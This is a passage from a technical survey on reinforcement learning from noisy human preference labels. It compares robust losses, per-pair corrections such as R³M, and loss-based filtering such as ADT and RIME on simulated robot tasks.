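Errors do less harm when labels are plentiful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test in which 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noise-free answers. Across model sizes, the results followed the same trend as with noise-free labels, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons. The test's labels came from the Bradley-Terry model, so most of the errors fell on close pairs, where they matter least. A robot trained on 500 labels with uniform noise has far fewer labels, and the errors are as likely to fall on clear pairs as on close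 ones.

### From a wrong reward to a wrong value

The policy follows the values that the critic estimates, not the reward model's scores themselves. Cheng and colleagues derive a bound on how far reward errors can distort these values. Let δ be the average absolute difference between learned and ground-truth reward over the states and actions that a policy visits. The two values then differ on average by at most

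$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

because the error at each future step counts with the same discount as the reward itself. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 100δ, so an average reward error of 0.05 can change a value by up to 5.

The values grow by the same factor of 100 as the error. A robot that earns the full reward of 1 at every step has a value of 100, so an error of 5 is still 5%. The error matters most when the robot compares actions with similar values. If two actions have true values of 60 and 58, an error of 5 is enough to make the worse one look better.

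Reaching the bound also requires errors that all have the same sign. Independent errors of size δ at each step would partly cancel and typically add up to about 7δ. But reward errors are seldom independent, because neighbouring states get similar scores. A robot that stands still in an overrated posture gets the same error at every step, so its total error comes close to 100δ.

The bound is too pessimistic about some errors. Adding 0.1 to every reward counts as an error of 0.1 per step and raises every value by 10, but does not change the best policy in episodes of fixed length. The bound also offers little protection, because it applies only to the states that the current policy visits. Training moves the policy towards states with high learned reward, including states that score highly by mistake, where δ may be much larger.

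### Losing the pre-trained behaviour

The damage can begin with the first labels. After unlabelled exploration, PEBBLE keeps the policy but resets the critic. The new critic learns from a reward model trained on only one session of labels. On Walker at ε = 0.3, that session contains 100 labels, about 30 of them wrong.

Cheng and colleagues found that, with 30% wrong labels, performance on Walker and Quadruped dropped sharply after the switch from exploration to learning from labels. By their account, the critic fits a biased reward and guides the policy poorly, which erases what the robot gained from exploration. Their method, RIME, reduces the drop by training the reward model before the switch.

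### How the errors feed back

The weakened policy then produces the next segments. If the robot has learned to crouch, most new segments show crouching, and the teacher has to choose between two crouches. Even a correct label gives the reward model little information about walking, and the mistake teacher is as likely to be wrong as before. These labels still count against the label budget. Walker has only ten sessions, so two or three uninformative ones use up much of the budget.

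Later feedback can also repair an error. When the policy adopts a posture more often because the reward model overrates it, clips of that posture enter the buffer, and most of the teacher's answers about them will be correct. Whether the reward model recovers depends on how many correct labels arrive before the feedback budget runs out, and on how far the policy has moved away from useful behaviour by then.

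Wrong labels did less damage in a language-model experiment without this loop. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a reward model on 10,000 labelled pairs of film reviews, with 40% of the labels reversed. The language model trained on that reward reached an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.99 for correct labels. The labelled pairs were fixed in advance, so a bad reward could not spoil later comparisons. But the language model could already write competent film reviews before this training, and the experiment used only pairs with a clear difference in quality, so the missing loop explains at most part of the milder result.

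### How far PEBBLE falls

In Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, PEBBLE's return on Walker falls from 877 with an oracle to 749 with 10% wrong labels and 431 with 30%. On Button Press, its success rate falls from 100% to 93% and then 22%. These figures understate the effect because the budget at 30% is twice that at 10%. The paper's appendix gives results with an equal budget at each error rate. In the table below, the first three error columns use the smaller budget, and the oracle scores come from a separate experiment.

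| Task | Smaller / larger budget | Oracle | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.3, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 / 1,000 | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 | 431 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 / 4,000 | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 | 165 |
| Button Press | 10,000 / 20,000 | 100% | 93.1% | 21.6% | 17.8% | 22.0% |
| Hammer | 20,000 / 80,000 | 37.5% | 36.6% | 20.0% | 15.7% | 8.6% |

On Walker, the return falls steadily, by about 260 points for each additional 10% of wrong labels. A return of 230 is close to failure, since RIME reached 217 with 10,000 labels at an error rate of 50%, where labels carry no information. On Quadruped, the return falls by more than half between the oracle's labels and 10% wrong labels. On Button Press, performance barely drops at 10% but collapses at 20%, and that drop is far too large to be chance.

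More labels rescue PEBBLE only on Walker, and only in part. Doubling the budget at ε = 0.3 adds 201 points there, but 40 on Quadruped and about 4 percentage points on Button Press. (The paper's main comparison lists 125 for Quadruped at ε = 0.3, which matches the appendix's result for 2,000 labels, although the stated budget is 4,000.)

Hammer provides a direct test of the formula for how many labels are needed, which gives four times as many at a 30% error rate as at 10%. PEBBLE gets labels in exactly this ratio, but it succeeds in 36.6% of attempts with 20,000 labels at ε = 0.1 and in only 8.6% with 80,000 at ε = 0.3. The result at 10% has a standard deviation of 41 percentage points, so the gap could be chance, but these figures don't suggest that the extra labels made up for the errors.

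Li and colleagues repeated the PEBBLE experiments, using the larger label budget at every error rate, and obtained similar results. On Walker with 1,000 labels, PEBBLE's returns were 563 at 20% error and 535 at 30%, compared with 656 and 431 in the earlier paper. On Quadruped with 4,000 labels, they were 175 and 130, compared with 212 and 165. All four differences are small for five runs, so PEBBLE's decline is better established than RIME's results on Walker, on which the two papers disagree.

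### Locomotion and manipulation

In the experiments of Li and colleagues, wrong labels hurt the three robot-arm tasks more than the three walking tasks, with each task's label budget held constant. When the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 30%, PEBBLE keeps 73% of its return on Cheetah, 62% on Walker and 49% on Quadruped. On the arm tasks, it keeps 18% on Hammer, 14% on Sweep Into and 12% on Button Press, even though each arm task gets at least five times as many labels as any walking task.

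At an error rate of 40%, Walker fails too, with a return of 127, while Cheetah still reaches 234. *TREND* likewise reports that PEBBLE fails completely on manipulation at this rate. On Hammer, the return is 462 at an error rate of 10%, 437 at 30% and 468 at 40%, with standard deviations below 30 at the two higher rates. The five runs probably end so close together at such a low return because none of the robots learned to use the hammer.

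A plausible explanation is that locomotion rewards partial skill, since a clumsy gait still covers ground and earns part of the reward at every step. The arm has to complete a sequence, so a reward error at one stage, such as grasping the hammer, can keep it from reaching the later stages. Cheetah may be the most robust task because its reward depends only on forward speed, so correct labels on very different clips all support the same simple rule.

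Low error rates don't fit this division. With 10% of labels wrong, the policy keeps nearly all of its success rate on Button Press but loses more than half its return on Quadruped. Success on Button Press is scored yes or no, so small faults in the reward don't lower the success rate as long as the arm still reaches the button, whereas a walking robot's return falls with every loss of speed or balance.

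### Methods that save labels

RUNE, MRN and SURF each extend PEBBLE to help it learn from fewer labels. RUNE gives the robot an extra reward for visiting states on which the reward networks disagree. MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the critic trained on it performs. SURF creates additional labels from the reward model's own predictions. Cheng and colleagues tested all three with the mistake teacher. The table shows average returns for the first three tasks and average success rates for the others, taken over five error rates from 10% to 30%.

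| Method | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped | Button Press | Sweep Into | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 692 | 605 | 209 | 50.1% | 19.1% | 26.2% |
| MRN | 537 | 539 | 140 | 43.5% | 14.7% | 6.4% |
| RUNE | 584 | 424 | 153 | 27.0% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
| SURF | 211 | 341 | 126 | 42.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% |

PEBBLE has the highest average in every column, although the differences on Sweep Into are too small to be meaningful. The ranking reverses most clearly for MRN. With correct labels from an oracle, MRN beats PEBBLE on Quadruped, Walker (914 against 877) and Hammer (67% against 37%), and both methods succeed every time at pressing the button. With wrong labels, MRN does worse than PEBBLE on all four tasks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods designed to learn more from each label depend more on the label being correct.

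The evidence on RUNE is mixed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, its returns under uniform noise are close to PEBBLE's on most tasks. On Cheetah with 30% wrong labels, for example, RUNE reaches 456 and PEBBLE 466. RUNE's large deficit on Cheetah in the table may therefore be due more to one laboratory's settings or code than to a weakness of the method.

SURF's losses on locomotion appear in both papers. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) introduced two techniques. The first adds four unlabelled pairs from the buffer to each training batch for every teacher-labelled pair. If the reward model gives one segment of an unlabelled pair a probability above 0.99 of being preferred, or 0.999 in some tasks, SURF treats that prediction as a label. The second cuts slightly shorter clips out of both segments and assumes the teacher's preference still holds.

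This works very well with a perfect teacher. On Window Open, another robot-arm task, SURF needed 400 labels to match the performance of training on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed about 2,500. Park and colleagues knew that wrong self-made labels could do harm, so they set the confidence threshold to keep them out.

The threshold excludes uncertain predictions but not confident mistakes. At an error rate of 10%, the labels support a prediction of about 0.9 for a typical pair. A prediction above 0.99 can be justified when two segments differ greatly in quality, but it can also come from a memorised mistake, and the program cannot tell the two cases apart. Each self-made label has only a weak pull, about 0.01 at the threshold. But there can be four of them for each teacher label, and they all reinforce what the model already predicts, which makes errors harder for later correct labels to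 undo. Cutting shorter clips spreads mistakes further, because one wrong answer then applies to many versions of the same pair.

Li and colleagues also suggest that labels the reward model makes itself amplify the teacher's errors, and their locomotion results are consistent with this. On Walker at 30% wrong labels, SURF's return is 93 and PEBBLE's is 535. But SURF does better than PEBBLE on Button Press at the same error rate (709 against 259), and its average return is also higher on Sweep Into and Hammer. The number of labels may account for the difference. The robot arm tasks get 20,000 labels or more, enough for the reward model to be right about most of the pairs it is sure of, while Walker gets 1,000. Park and colleagues tested SURF's two techniques separately only with a perfect teacher, so it is unclear which of them lowers the return on Walker.

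## Training objectives that limit the pull of a wrong label

With the cross-entropy loss, a wrong label produces the largest gradient when the reward model already ranks the pair correctly and confidently. Several methods keep every label but change the loss or the target to reduce the influence of any one label. Unlike filtering methods, which drop or reverse labels that seem wrong, they don't need to identify the wrong labels.

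To compare these methods, let $q$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the segment the label favours. The cross-entropy loss is $-\ln q$, and its pull on the reward gap, meaning the magnitude of its gradient, is $1-q$. If the model gives the better of two segments a probability of 0.99, $q$ is 0.99 when the label is correct and 0.01 when it is wrong.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing moves every label part of the way towards a tie:

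$$\tilde y = (1-r)\,y + \frac{r}{2}\,(1, 1).$$

Cheng and colleagues tested label smoothing with $r = 0.1$, which turns a label of (1, 0) into (0.95, 0.05). The loss on that pair is then smallest at $q = 0.95, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.9. Smoothing therefore keeps the reward model from becoming extremely confident about any single label, including a wrong one it has memorised.

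Label smoothing treats all labels alike, so it cannot identify the wrong ones, and it hardly reduces their pull. If the model gives the correct preference a probability of 0.99, lowering the target from 1 to 0.95 reduces the pull of a wrong label only from 0.99 to 0.94. A correct label on the same pair then pulls in the wrong direction, with a strength of 0.04, because the prediction is above the new target.

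Label smoothing has the same average effect as reversing 5% of the labels at random, because the smoothed loss equals 95% of the loss on the original label plus 5% of the loss on the reversed label. If the labels already have an error rate of ε = 0.3, smoothing raises the effective error rate to 32% and lowers the best prediction for a typical pair from 0.70 to 0.68.

The value of $r$ matches an assumption that Christiano and colleagues made in 2017, that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however different the two clips are. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the error rate is 5%. The average label for a clear pair is then $0.9y + 0.05$, which is exactly the smoothed target. But Christiano and colleagues left the labels alone and adjusted the reward model's prediction instead:

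$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05.$$

The two adjustments look alike but affect a wrong label very differently. With the adjusted prediction, a label's pull is

$$(1-q) \times \frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.05}.$$

The fraction is the current reward model's estimate of the probability that the teacher compared the segments rather than answering at random. For a wrong label with $q = 0.01$, the fraction is about 0.15, which reduces the pull from 0.99 to 0.15. For a correct label with $q = 0.99$, it is about 0.95, so the pull hardly changes. If 5% of the labels are wrong, as the formula assumes, this version doesn't compress the learned reward either, because the adjusted prediction matches the labels only when $P$ reaches 1.

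### Mean absolute error and t-CE

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a label that the model finds very unlikely can cause a very large loss. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the distance between the label and the prediction, $1-q$, which never exceeds 1. Its pull on the reward gap is

$$q\,(1-q).$$

This product stays the same when $q$ and $1-q$ are swapped, so a correct and a wrong label on the same pair always pull with equal strength. At a prediction of 0.99, that strength is about 0.01.

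With MAE, the majority label therefore determines the direction of training. In the earlier example of 500 labels with 10% errors, the cross-entropy pulls balanced at a prediction of 0.9, with 45 on each side. At the same prediction under MAE, the 450 correct labels have a combined pull of 40.5 and the 50 wrong ones 4.5, so the gap keeps widening. Under uniform noise, this holds for any error rate below one half, even if the rate is unknown.

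The truncated loss t-CE, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2021, lies between the two. It keeps the first $t$ terms of the series for $-\ln q$:

$$L_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{(1-q)^i}{i}, \qquad \text{with pull } (1-q)\big[1-(1-q)^t\big].$$

With $t = 1$ this loss is MAE, and as $t$ grows it approaches cross-entropy. Cheng and colleagues used $t = 4$, which caps the loss at about 2.08 and reduces the pull of a wrong label at $q = 0.01$ from 0.99 under cross-entropy to 0.04. If fewer than 20% of the labels are wrong, the correct ones keep widening the gap, as with MAE. At ε = 0.3, the pulls of correct and wrong labels balance at a prediction of about 0.80, compared with 0.70 for cross-entropy.

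Cheng and colleagues added all three changes to PEBBLE and tested them with a mistake teacher at ε = 0.3. The table gives average returns for Walker and Quadruped and success rates for the other two tasks.

| Training loss | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (plain PEBBLE) | 431 | 125 | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| MAE | 453 | 246 | 71.2% | 17.8% |
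| t-CE | 548 | 234 | 36.0% | 20.2% |

Label smoothing did no better than plain PEBBLE on three tasks, and its gain on Button Press could easily be due to chance. The formulas predict this, since smoothing barely changes the balance between correct and wrong labels.

MAE more than tripled the success rate on Button Press, a gain too large to be chance even with only five runs. Its success rate was close to the 74% that ADT, the simpler of the two filtering methods, reached in the same comparison. On Quadruped, both bounded losses nearly doubled the return, but that gain may be smaller than it looks because PEBBLE reached 165 in the separate test with the full label budget.

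The results on Walker are less clear. MAE's average is only 22 points above PEBBLE's, with a standard deviation of 295, so some robots must have walked well while others barely learned. t-CE leads PEBBLE by about one standard error. The number of labels may explain the difference between tasks. MAE learns slowly from labels that contradict the reward model, whether they are right or wrong, and Walker has 1,000 labels, compared with 20,000 for Button Press. The comparison covers only ε = 0.3, so it doesn't show how much these losses would reduce performance with a reliable teacher.

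### R³M: a correction for each pair

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as outliers. Their method, R³M, gives each pair its own correction δ, which can account for a surprising label without a change in the reward. Write $g$ for the reward gap in favour of the segment the label prefers, so that $q = \sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. For each pair, R³M minimises

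$$-\ln \sigma(g + \delta) + \lambda\,|\delta|.$$

Without the second term, the corrections could fit every label and the reward model would learn nothing. This term, the ℓ1 penalty λ|δ|, increases the loss with the size of each correction and sets many of them to exactly zero.

Training alternates between the corrections and the reward model. With the reward model fixed, the best correction follows from comparing two rates. Raising δ lowers the first term at the rate $1-\sigma(g+\delta)$ and raises the penalty at the rate λ. It pays to raise δ until the two rates are equal, at $\sigma(g+\delta) = 1-\lambda$. A negative δ would make both terms worse. The solution is therefore

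$$\delta = \max\!\left(\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} - g,\; 0\right).$$

The program then holds δ fixed and takes a gradient step on the reward model. The pair's pull is now $1-\sigma(g+\delta)$. This equals λ if the correction is positive, and the ordinary $1-q$ if it is zero. In short,

$$\text{pull} = \min(1-q,\; \lambda).$$

If λ = 0.1 and a pair with a prediction of 0.99 has a wrong label, the gap $g$ is −4.6, the correction is 2.2 + 4.6 = 6.8, and the pull falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Because the correction has an exact formula, it adds almost no computing time.

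A positive correction does not by itself mean that a label is wrong. Early in training, when all gaps are near zero, every pair gets a correction of about 2.2 and pulls with a strength of 0.1. The correct labels, being the majority, determine the direction, as with MAE. As the reward model improves, correctly labelled pairs with clear differences rise above 0.9 and lose their corrections, while most wrong labels keep theirs. Bukharin and colleagues checked this for one level of each type of error they simulated and found far more wrong labels among pairs with positive corrections than among the rest.

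The table compares the pull of one wrong label under each objective when the model gives the better segment a probability of 0.73, 0.90 or 0.99. The last column shows the prediction at which the pulls of correct and wrong labels balance if 30% of the labels are wrong.

| Objective | Pull at 0.73 | Pull at 0.90 | Pull at 0.99 | Balance at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
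| Smoothed label, r = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Adjusted prediction, 10% random answers | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| t-CE, t = 4 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| R³M, λ = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| MAE | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 | no limit |

### What the R³M theorem covers

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the reward estimate approaches the true reward as labels accumulate, under certain conditions. The proof covers decisions of a single step with finitely many states and actions. Let $n$ be the number of labels, $s$ the number of corrupted ones, and $|S||A|$ the number of combinations of state and action. With high probability, the average squared error of the reward gaps on the compared pairs is at most

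$$\frac{4}{c^2}\cdot\frac{4s + C_0\,|S||A|}{n},$$

where $c$ and $C_0$ are constants. If $s$ is no larger than $|S||A|$, the error shrinks as fast as it would with perfect labels.

The bound goes to zero only if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the total. If that number grew like $\sqrt{n}$, 1,000 labels would contain about 32 errors and 100,000 labels about 316, so the error rate would fall from 3.2% to 0.3%. But with a mistake teacher at ε = 0.1, $s$ is always about $0.1n$, so the first part of the bound stays the same however many labels the teacher gives.

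The theorem also does not show that the corrections help. Its objective averages the loss over the $n$ pairs but sums the penalties, with λ set to $1/n$. For a single pair, this is equivalent to limiting the pull to 1. The cross-entropy pull is always below 1, so every correction is zero and the method reduces to ordinary training. The theorem therefore shows that ordinary training also tolerates a small number of errors, and the case for R³M depends on its experiments.

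### R³M on simulated robots

The experiments use the HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper robots from the PyBullet simulator. The policies trained for 2 million steps with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from data collected by the current policy. Results are normalised returns averaged over ten runs.

Bukharin and colleagues simulated three types of error. The first two come from a stochastic and a myopic teacher, as in B-Pref. For the third, which they call irrational, they reversed the labels of the clearest pairs in each batch, those with the largest true difference in reward. The table shows the results for irrational errors, with cross-entropy first and R³M second.

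| Robot | 6% reversed | 12.5% reversed | 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.09 / 0.21 |
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.21 / 0.26 |
| Hopper | 0.19 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.16 |

R³M scored higher in eight of these nine cases, but most of the gains are small, and neither method learned much at 25%. Limiting the pull helps less here than one would expect from the formula. The pull acts on the difference between two segments, and the irrational teacher reverses the pairs that differ most, so each wrong label can still move the reward model further than a typical correct one.

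The gains were larger with the stochastic teacher. When the teacher's choices were half as sensitive to reward differences as in the Bradley-Terry model, Ant's score rose from 0.67 to 0.85 and Hopper's from 0.41 to 0.65. Hopper's gain is nearly three standard errors and Ant's about 1.6. With the myopic teacher at its most short-sighted setting, HalfCheetah's score rose from 0.69 to 0.79.

Surprisingly, R³M helps most with stochastic errors. These errors follow the same kind of formula that ordinary training assumes, so cross-entropy should learn the right ranking given enough labels. R³M may have helped by reducing the memorising of single labels. Tuning may also have contributed, because R³M has an extra setting, λ, and Bukharin and colleagues chose settings by the return of the finished policy. R³M did better in 26 of 27 comparisons across all three types of error, so chance alone can't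 explain the pattern.

These robot experiments use neither uniform noise nor PEBBLE, so their scores can't be compared with those of MAE and t-CE. Bukharin and colleagues did reverse labels at random in tests with language models, where R³M also beat the standard method. On the original human labels for those tests, R³M made corrections for 1.2% of the pairs in a dialogue dataset and 10.8% in a summarisation dataset. These shares depend on λ as well as on the labels, so they are not estimates of how often people err.

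### Weighting labels by confidence

The bounded losses and R³M all multiply the cross-entropy pull $1-q$ by a weight that shrinks as the reward model's prediction moves further from the label. The weight is $q$ for MAE, $1-(1-q)^t$ for t-CE and $\min(1, \lambda/(1-q))$ for R³M. A method can also estimate such weights explicitly. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Gong and colleagues' adaptive confidence-aware method (2025) models the reliability of each comparison separately.

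Weights of this kind also weaken correct labels that contradict the reward model's mistakes. Suppose the model overrates crouching and gives a crouch a probability of 0.99 of being preferred over a normal step. A correct label for that pair has $q = 0.01$. Its pull is 0.99 under cross-entropy, but only 0.01 under MAE and 0.04 under t-CE. Under R³M with λ = 0.1, the pull stays at 0.1 however confident the model is. The size of the pull matters in an online method like PEBBLE, where later labels are the main way to correct an early error.

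A related method adjusts the size of the reward gap learned from each label. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* adds a scaling parameter for each pair, because a label doesn't show how strong the preference is. The method is meant to handle uncertainty about preference strength, and a positive scale can't reverse the direction of a wrong label.

### Blending pairs and labels

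MCP, short for mixing corrupted preferences, leaves the loss alone and changes the training data. Heo and colleagues, who published it in 2025, based it on mixup, a general technique that trains a network on weighted averages of its examples. For two labelled pairs $x_A$ and $x_B$ and a random weight $\mu$ between 0 and 1, mixup creates

$$x = \mu\,x_A + (1-\mu)\,x_B, \qquad y = \mu\,y_A + (1-\mu)\,y_B.$$

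Suppose both pairs list the better segment first, but the second pair's label is wrong. With μ = 0.7, the blended label is (0.7, 0.3), which still favours the right order and trains the model towards a modest gap of 0.85. With μ = 0.3, the blended label is (0.3, 0.7), which favours the wrong order, though less strongly than the original wrong label did. Because the weights change each time, the network rarely trains on the same example twice, which makes single mistakes harder to memorise.

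However, blending doesn't reduce the average error. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the average blended label for such pairs is (0.7, 0.3), the same as without blending. Blending also spreads the errors, because at that rate about 51% of blends contain at least one wrong label. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of MCP. In general work on noisy labels, *SelectMix* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) objects to indiscriminate mixing for the same reason, and its method first uses the network's confidence to look for doubtful examples.

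Hosseini and colleagues used MCP as a baseline in a test where one teacher in four preferred the worse segment. MCP's success rate on Sweep Into stayed near zero, as did PEBBLE's. MCP was not designed for such a teacher, so this result is weak evidence about how it handles random mistakes.

### Discarding reward models in batches

Xie and colleagues proposed hypothesis space batch cutting (HSBC), which starts with all the reward functions that a network can represent and uses each batch of labels to rule some out. Each round has three steps.

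1. The program finds 16 reward networks that the earlier batches have not ruled out.
2. It generates new behaviour using the average of their rewards, and asks the teacher about ten pairs on which the networks disagree.
3. A network gets one vote for each of the ten labels it agrees with. The program rules out every network with too few votes.

If a network needs the votes of all ten labels in a batch, a single wrong label permanently rules out the true reward. HSBC therefore requires only a share $1-\gamma$ of the votes, where γ is the conservativeness level. With γ = 0.2, a network needs eight votes out of ten, so the true reward is kept as long as no batch contains more than two wrong labels. A wrong label removes one vote from a network, whether the network disagrees with it slightly or strongly.

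No program can list all possible networks, so Xie and colleagues train the 16 networks to satisfy a smooth version of the rule. Each vote becomes a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the reward gap as $q$ does. Summing these votes amounts to using MAE within the batch. HSBC adds a threshold, so once a network has enough votes in a batch, the remaining labels, which may be the wrong ones, have little further effect on it.

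Xie and colleagues compared HSBC with cross-entropy training in the style of PEBBLE. Both methods use a planner instead of training a policy. The planner tries many action sequences in the simulator and picks those with the highest learned reward. The table gives average returns over five runs, with cross-entropy first and HSBC second.

| Task | True reward | No errors | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
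|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 149 | 143 / 138 | 101 / 137 | 52 / 131 | 43 / 111 |
| Walker | 473 | 444 / 459 | 421 / 441 | 402 / 447 | 277 / 417 |
| Humanoid | 210 | 107 / 135 | 86 / 148 | 84 / 118 | 69 / 107 |

With perfect labels, HSBC and cross-entropy perform similarly on Walker and on Cartpole, where a cart has to swing up a pole. With 30% wrong labels, HSBC keeps 91% of its return on Walker and 81% on Cartpole, while cross-entropy keeps 62% and 30%. These gaps are far larger than chance would produce. Wrong labels still hurt HSBC on a four-legged robot that has to stand on its back feet, where 20% wrong labels lowered its score from −44 to −76 and cross-entropy's from −62 to −101.

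Two details of the comparison favour HSBC. It averages 16 reward networks while the baseline averages three, and averaging more networks could by itself smooth out some errors. For the three tasks in the table, Xie and colleagues set γ to the true error rate. The label budget also changed with the error rate, from 800 labels on Walker without errors to 1,200 at 20%, so the table understates how much wrong labels harm both methods.

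The Walker returns aren't comparable with PEBBLE's either, because these episodes last 500 steps and use a different reward formula. A planner also has no critic whose value estimates a faulty reward could distort, which may be why cross-entropy loses only about 10% of its return here at ε = 0.2.

### When the assumed error rate is wrong

Several of these methods contain a guess about ε. The adjusted prediction shows most simply what a wrong guess does. If the formula assumes an error rate $a$ and the true rate is ε, the best prediction for a clear pair is

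$$P = \frac{1-\varepsilon-a}{1-2a},$$

or 1 if the fraction is larger than 1. Christiano and colleagues' assumption corresponds to $a = 0.05$. With 30% wrong labels, the prediction is then 0.72, hardly better than the 0.70 of plain cross-entropy. With $a = 0.3$ it is 1, and the compression disappears.

Assuming too high an error rate makes the reward model exaggerate small differences between segments. Suppose that two segments are almost equally good and that a careful teacher prefers the first 70% of the time. A formula that assumes 30% of labels are wrong treats this split as a unanimous preference, so the reward model learns a large difference between the segments.

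In HSBC, guessing γ too low is riskier than guessing it too high, because the program cannot bring back a network it has ruled out. Xie and colleagues tested four values of γ on Walker with 20% wrong labels. Performance dropped sharply at γ = 0, while γ = 0.3 worked about as well as the correct value. They expect a higher γ to generally require more labels, since each batch then rules out less.

HSBC's guarantee needs a limit on the errors in every batch, so knowing the average error rate isn't enough. If a teacher makes mistakes independently at a rate of 20%, about 32% of batches of ten contain more than two. Over the 120 batches of the Walker experiment, the strict rule with γ = 0.2 would almost certainly discard the true reward. To keep it with 95% probability, γ would have to be about 0.7, and a network that agreed with only three labels out of ten could then also be kept. The simulated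 teacher in the experiments reversed a random selection of labels within each batch, which suggests that every batch had the same number of errors, whereas a person's mistakes would be less evenly spread.

R³M doesn't need a value for ε, but it does need one for λ. Bukharin and colleagues found that values of λ near the one they chose also beat cross-entropy in a test with the myopic teacher. But they chose λ by comparing true returns, which aren't available with a human teacher.

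MAE has no such setting, but like all the other methods, it assumes that correct labels outnumber wrong ones among pairs that the reward model represents similarly. This holds for uniform noise with any ε below one half, but it fails when a teacher consistently misjudges one kind of movement, even if the teacher's overall error rate is low. Most labels for that movement are then wrong, and once the reward model has learned from them, a bounded loss reduces the influence of the few correct ones.

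## Filtering and reversing suspicious labels

A filter goes further than a bounded loss by removing the labels that are most likely to be wrong. Some filters also reverse a label if the evidence against it is strong enough, which can make a wrong label usable. This evidence comes from the reward model's predictions, so filtering needs no extra answers from the teacher. However, those predictions then affect which data the reward model is trained on.

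### The small-loss principle

These filters rely on the small-loss principle, the assumption that labels the reward model fits easily early in training are probably correct. Correct labels are easier to fit because they support the same general rules, whereas the model can fit a random mistake only as an exception.

Much of the support for this idea comes from image recognition. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared networks trained on real images with networks trained on noise. It found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual examples.

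After a few passes over the labels, a reward model might give the better segment of a typical pair a probability of 0.7. A correct label then has a loss of $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$ and a wrong one a loss of $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$. If training continues until the model memorises the wrong label and gives the worse segment a probability of 0.9, that label's loss falls to about 0.11 and no longer distinguishes it from a correct label.

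In *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) observed both stages in a recommender system, which learns people's tastes from what they click or buy. They counted a click on a news article as mistaken if the reader left within ten seconds. Mistaken clicks had clearly higher losses than genuine ones in the first 1,000 training steps, but about the same losses by the end of training.

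A high loss can also mean that a correct label is hard to fit. Two nearly equal segments give a loss of about 0.69 whichever one the teacher prefers. A movement the robot has just discovered can give a much higher loss, because the reward model has not been trained on anything like it. A filter based only on loss will discard some of these correct labels along with the mistakes.

### Dropping the labels with the highest loss

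Wang and colleagues turned their observation into a method called adaptive denoising training (ADT). At each training step $t$, it drops the share

$$\min(a\,t,\; m)$$

of the labels, starting with those that have the highest loss. The share starts at zero, because the losses of an untrained network carry no information about which labels are wrong. It then rises steadily at rate $a$ until it reaches the cap $m$, which keeps the filter from discarding too much data. The method assumes that wrong labels are a minority.

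Cheng and colleagues added ADT to PEBBLE with a cap of 30%, which it reached after 100 steps on the walking tasks and 1,000 on the robot arm. At an error rate of 30%, the success rate rose from 22% to 74% on Button Press and from 9% to 38% on Hammer. The return rose from 125 to 295 on Quadruped and from 431 to 572 on Walker, but the Walker runs vary so much that the gain there could be due to chance.

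A filter can be useful without finding every wrong label. If 300 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the filter drops 300 labels, 240 of which are wrong, the remaining 700 include 60 wrong labels. The error rate falls from 30% to about 9%.

The weak point is the cap, which is in effect a guess about the error rate. If only 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, a 30% cap discards at least 200 correct ones. These are the correct labels that the model fits worst, so they are often the ones it could learn most from.

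### A lower limit on the loss of a wrong label

RIME (Cheng et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, July 2024) replaces the fixed share with a threshold on the loss, so it can discard many labels when many look wrong and few when the teacher is reliable. It measures the mismatch between a label and a prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a strict preference, this equals the cross-entropy loss $-\ln q$, where $q$ is again the model's probability for the segment the label favours.

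To derive the threshold, assume that every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the truly better segment of a pair.

1. A correct label on this pair has a loss of $-\ln p$. Since this is at most ρ, $p$ is at least $e^{-\rho}$.
2. The worse segment has a probability of $1-p$, which is therefore at most $1-e^{-\rho}$.
3. A wrong label favours the worse segment, so its loss is

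$$-\ln(1-p) \;\ge\; -\ln\!\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right).$$

For small ρ, this bound is close to $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$, the simpler formula on which RIME builds its threshold.

| Highest loss of a correct label (ρ) | Lowest probability of the better segment | Lowest loss of a wrong label | $-\ln\rho + \rho/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
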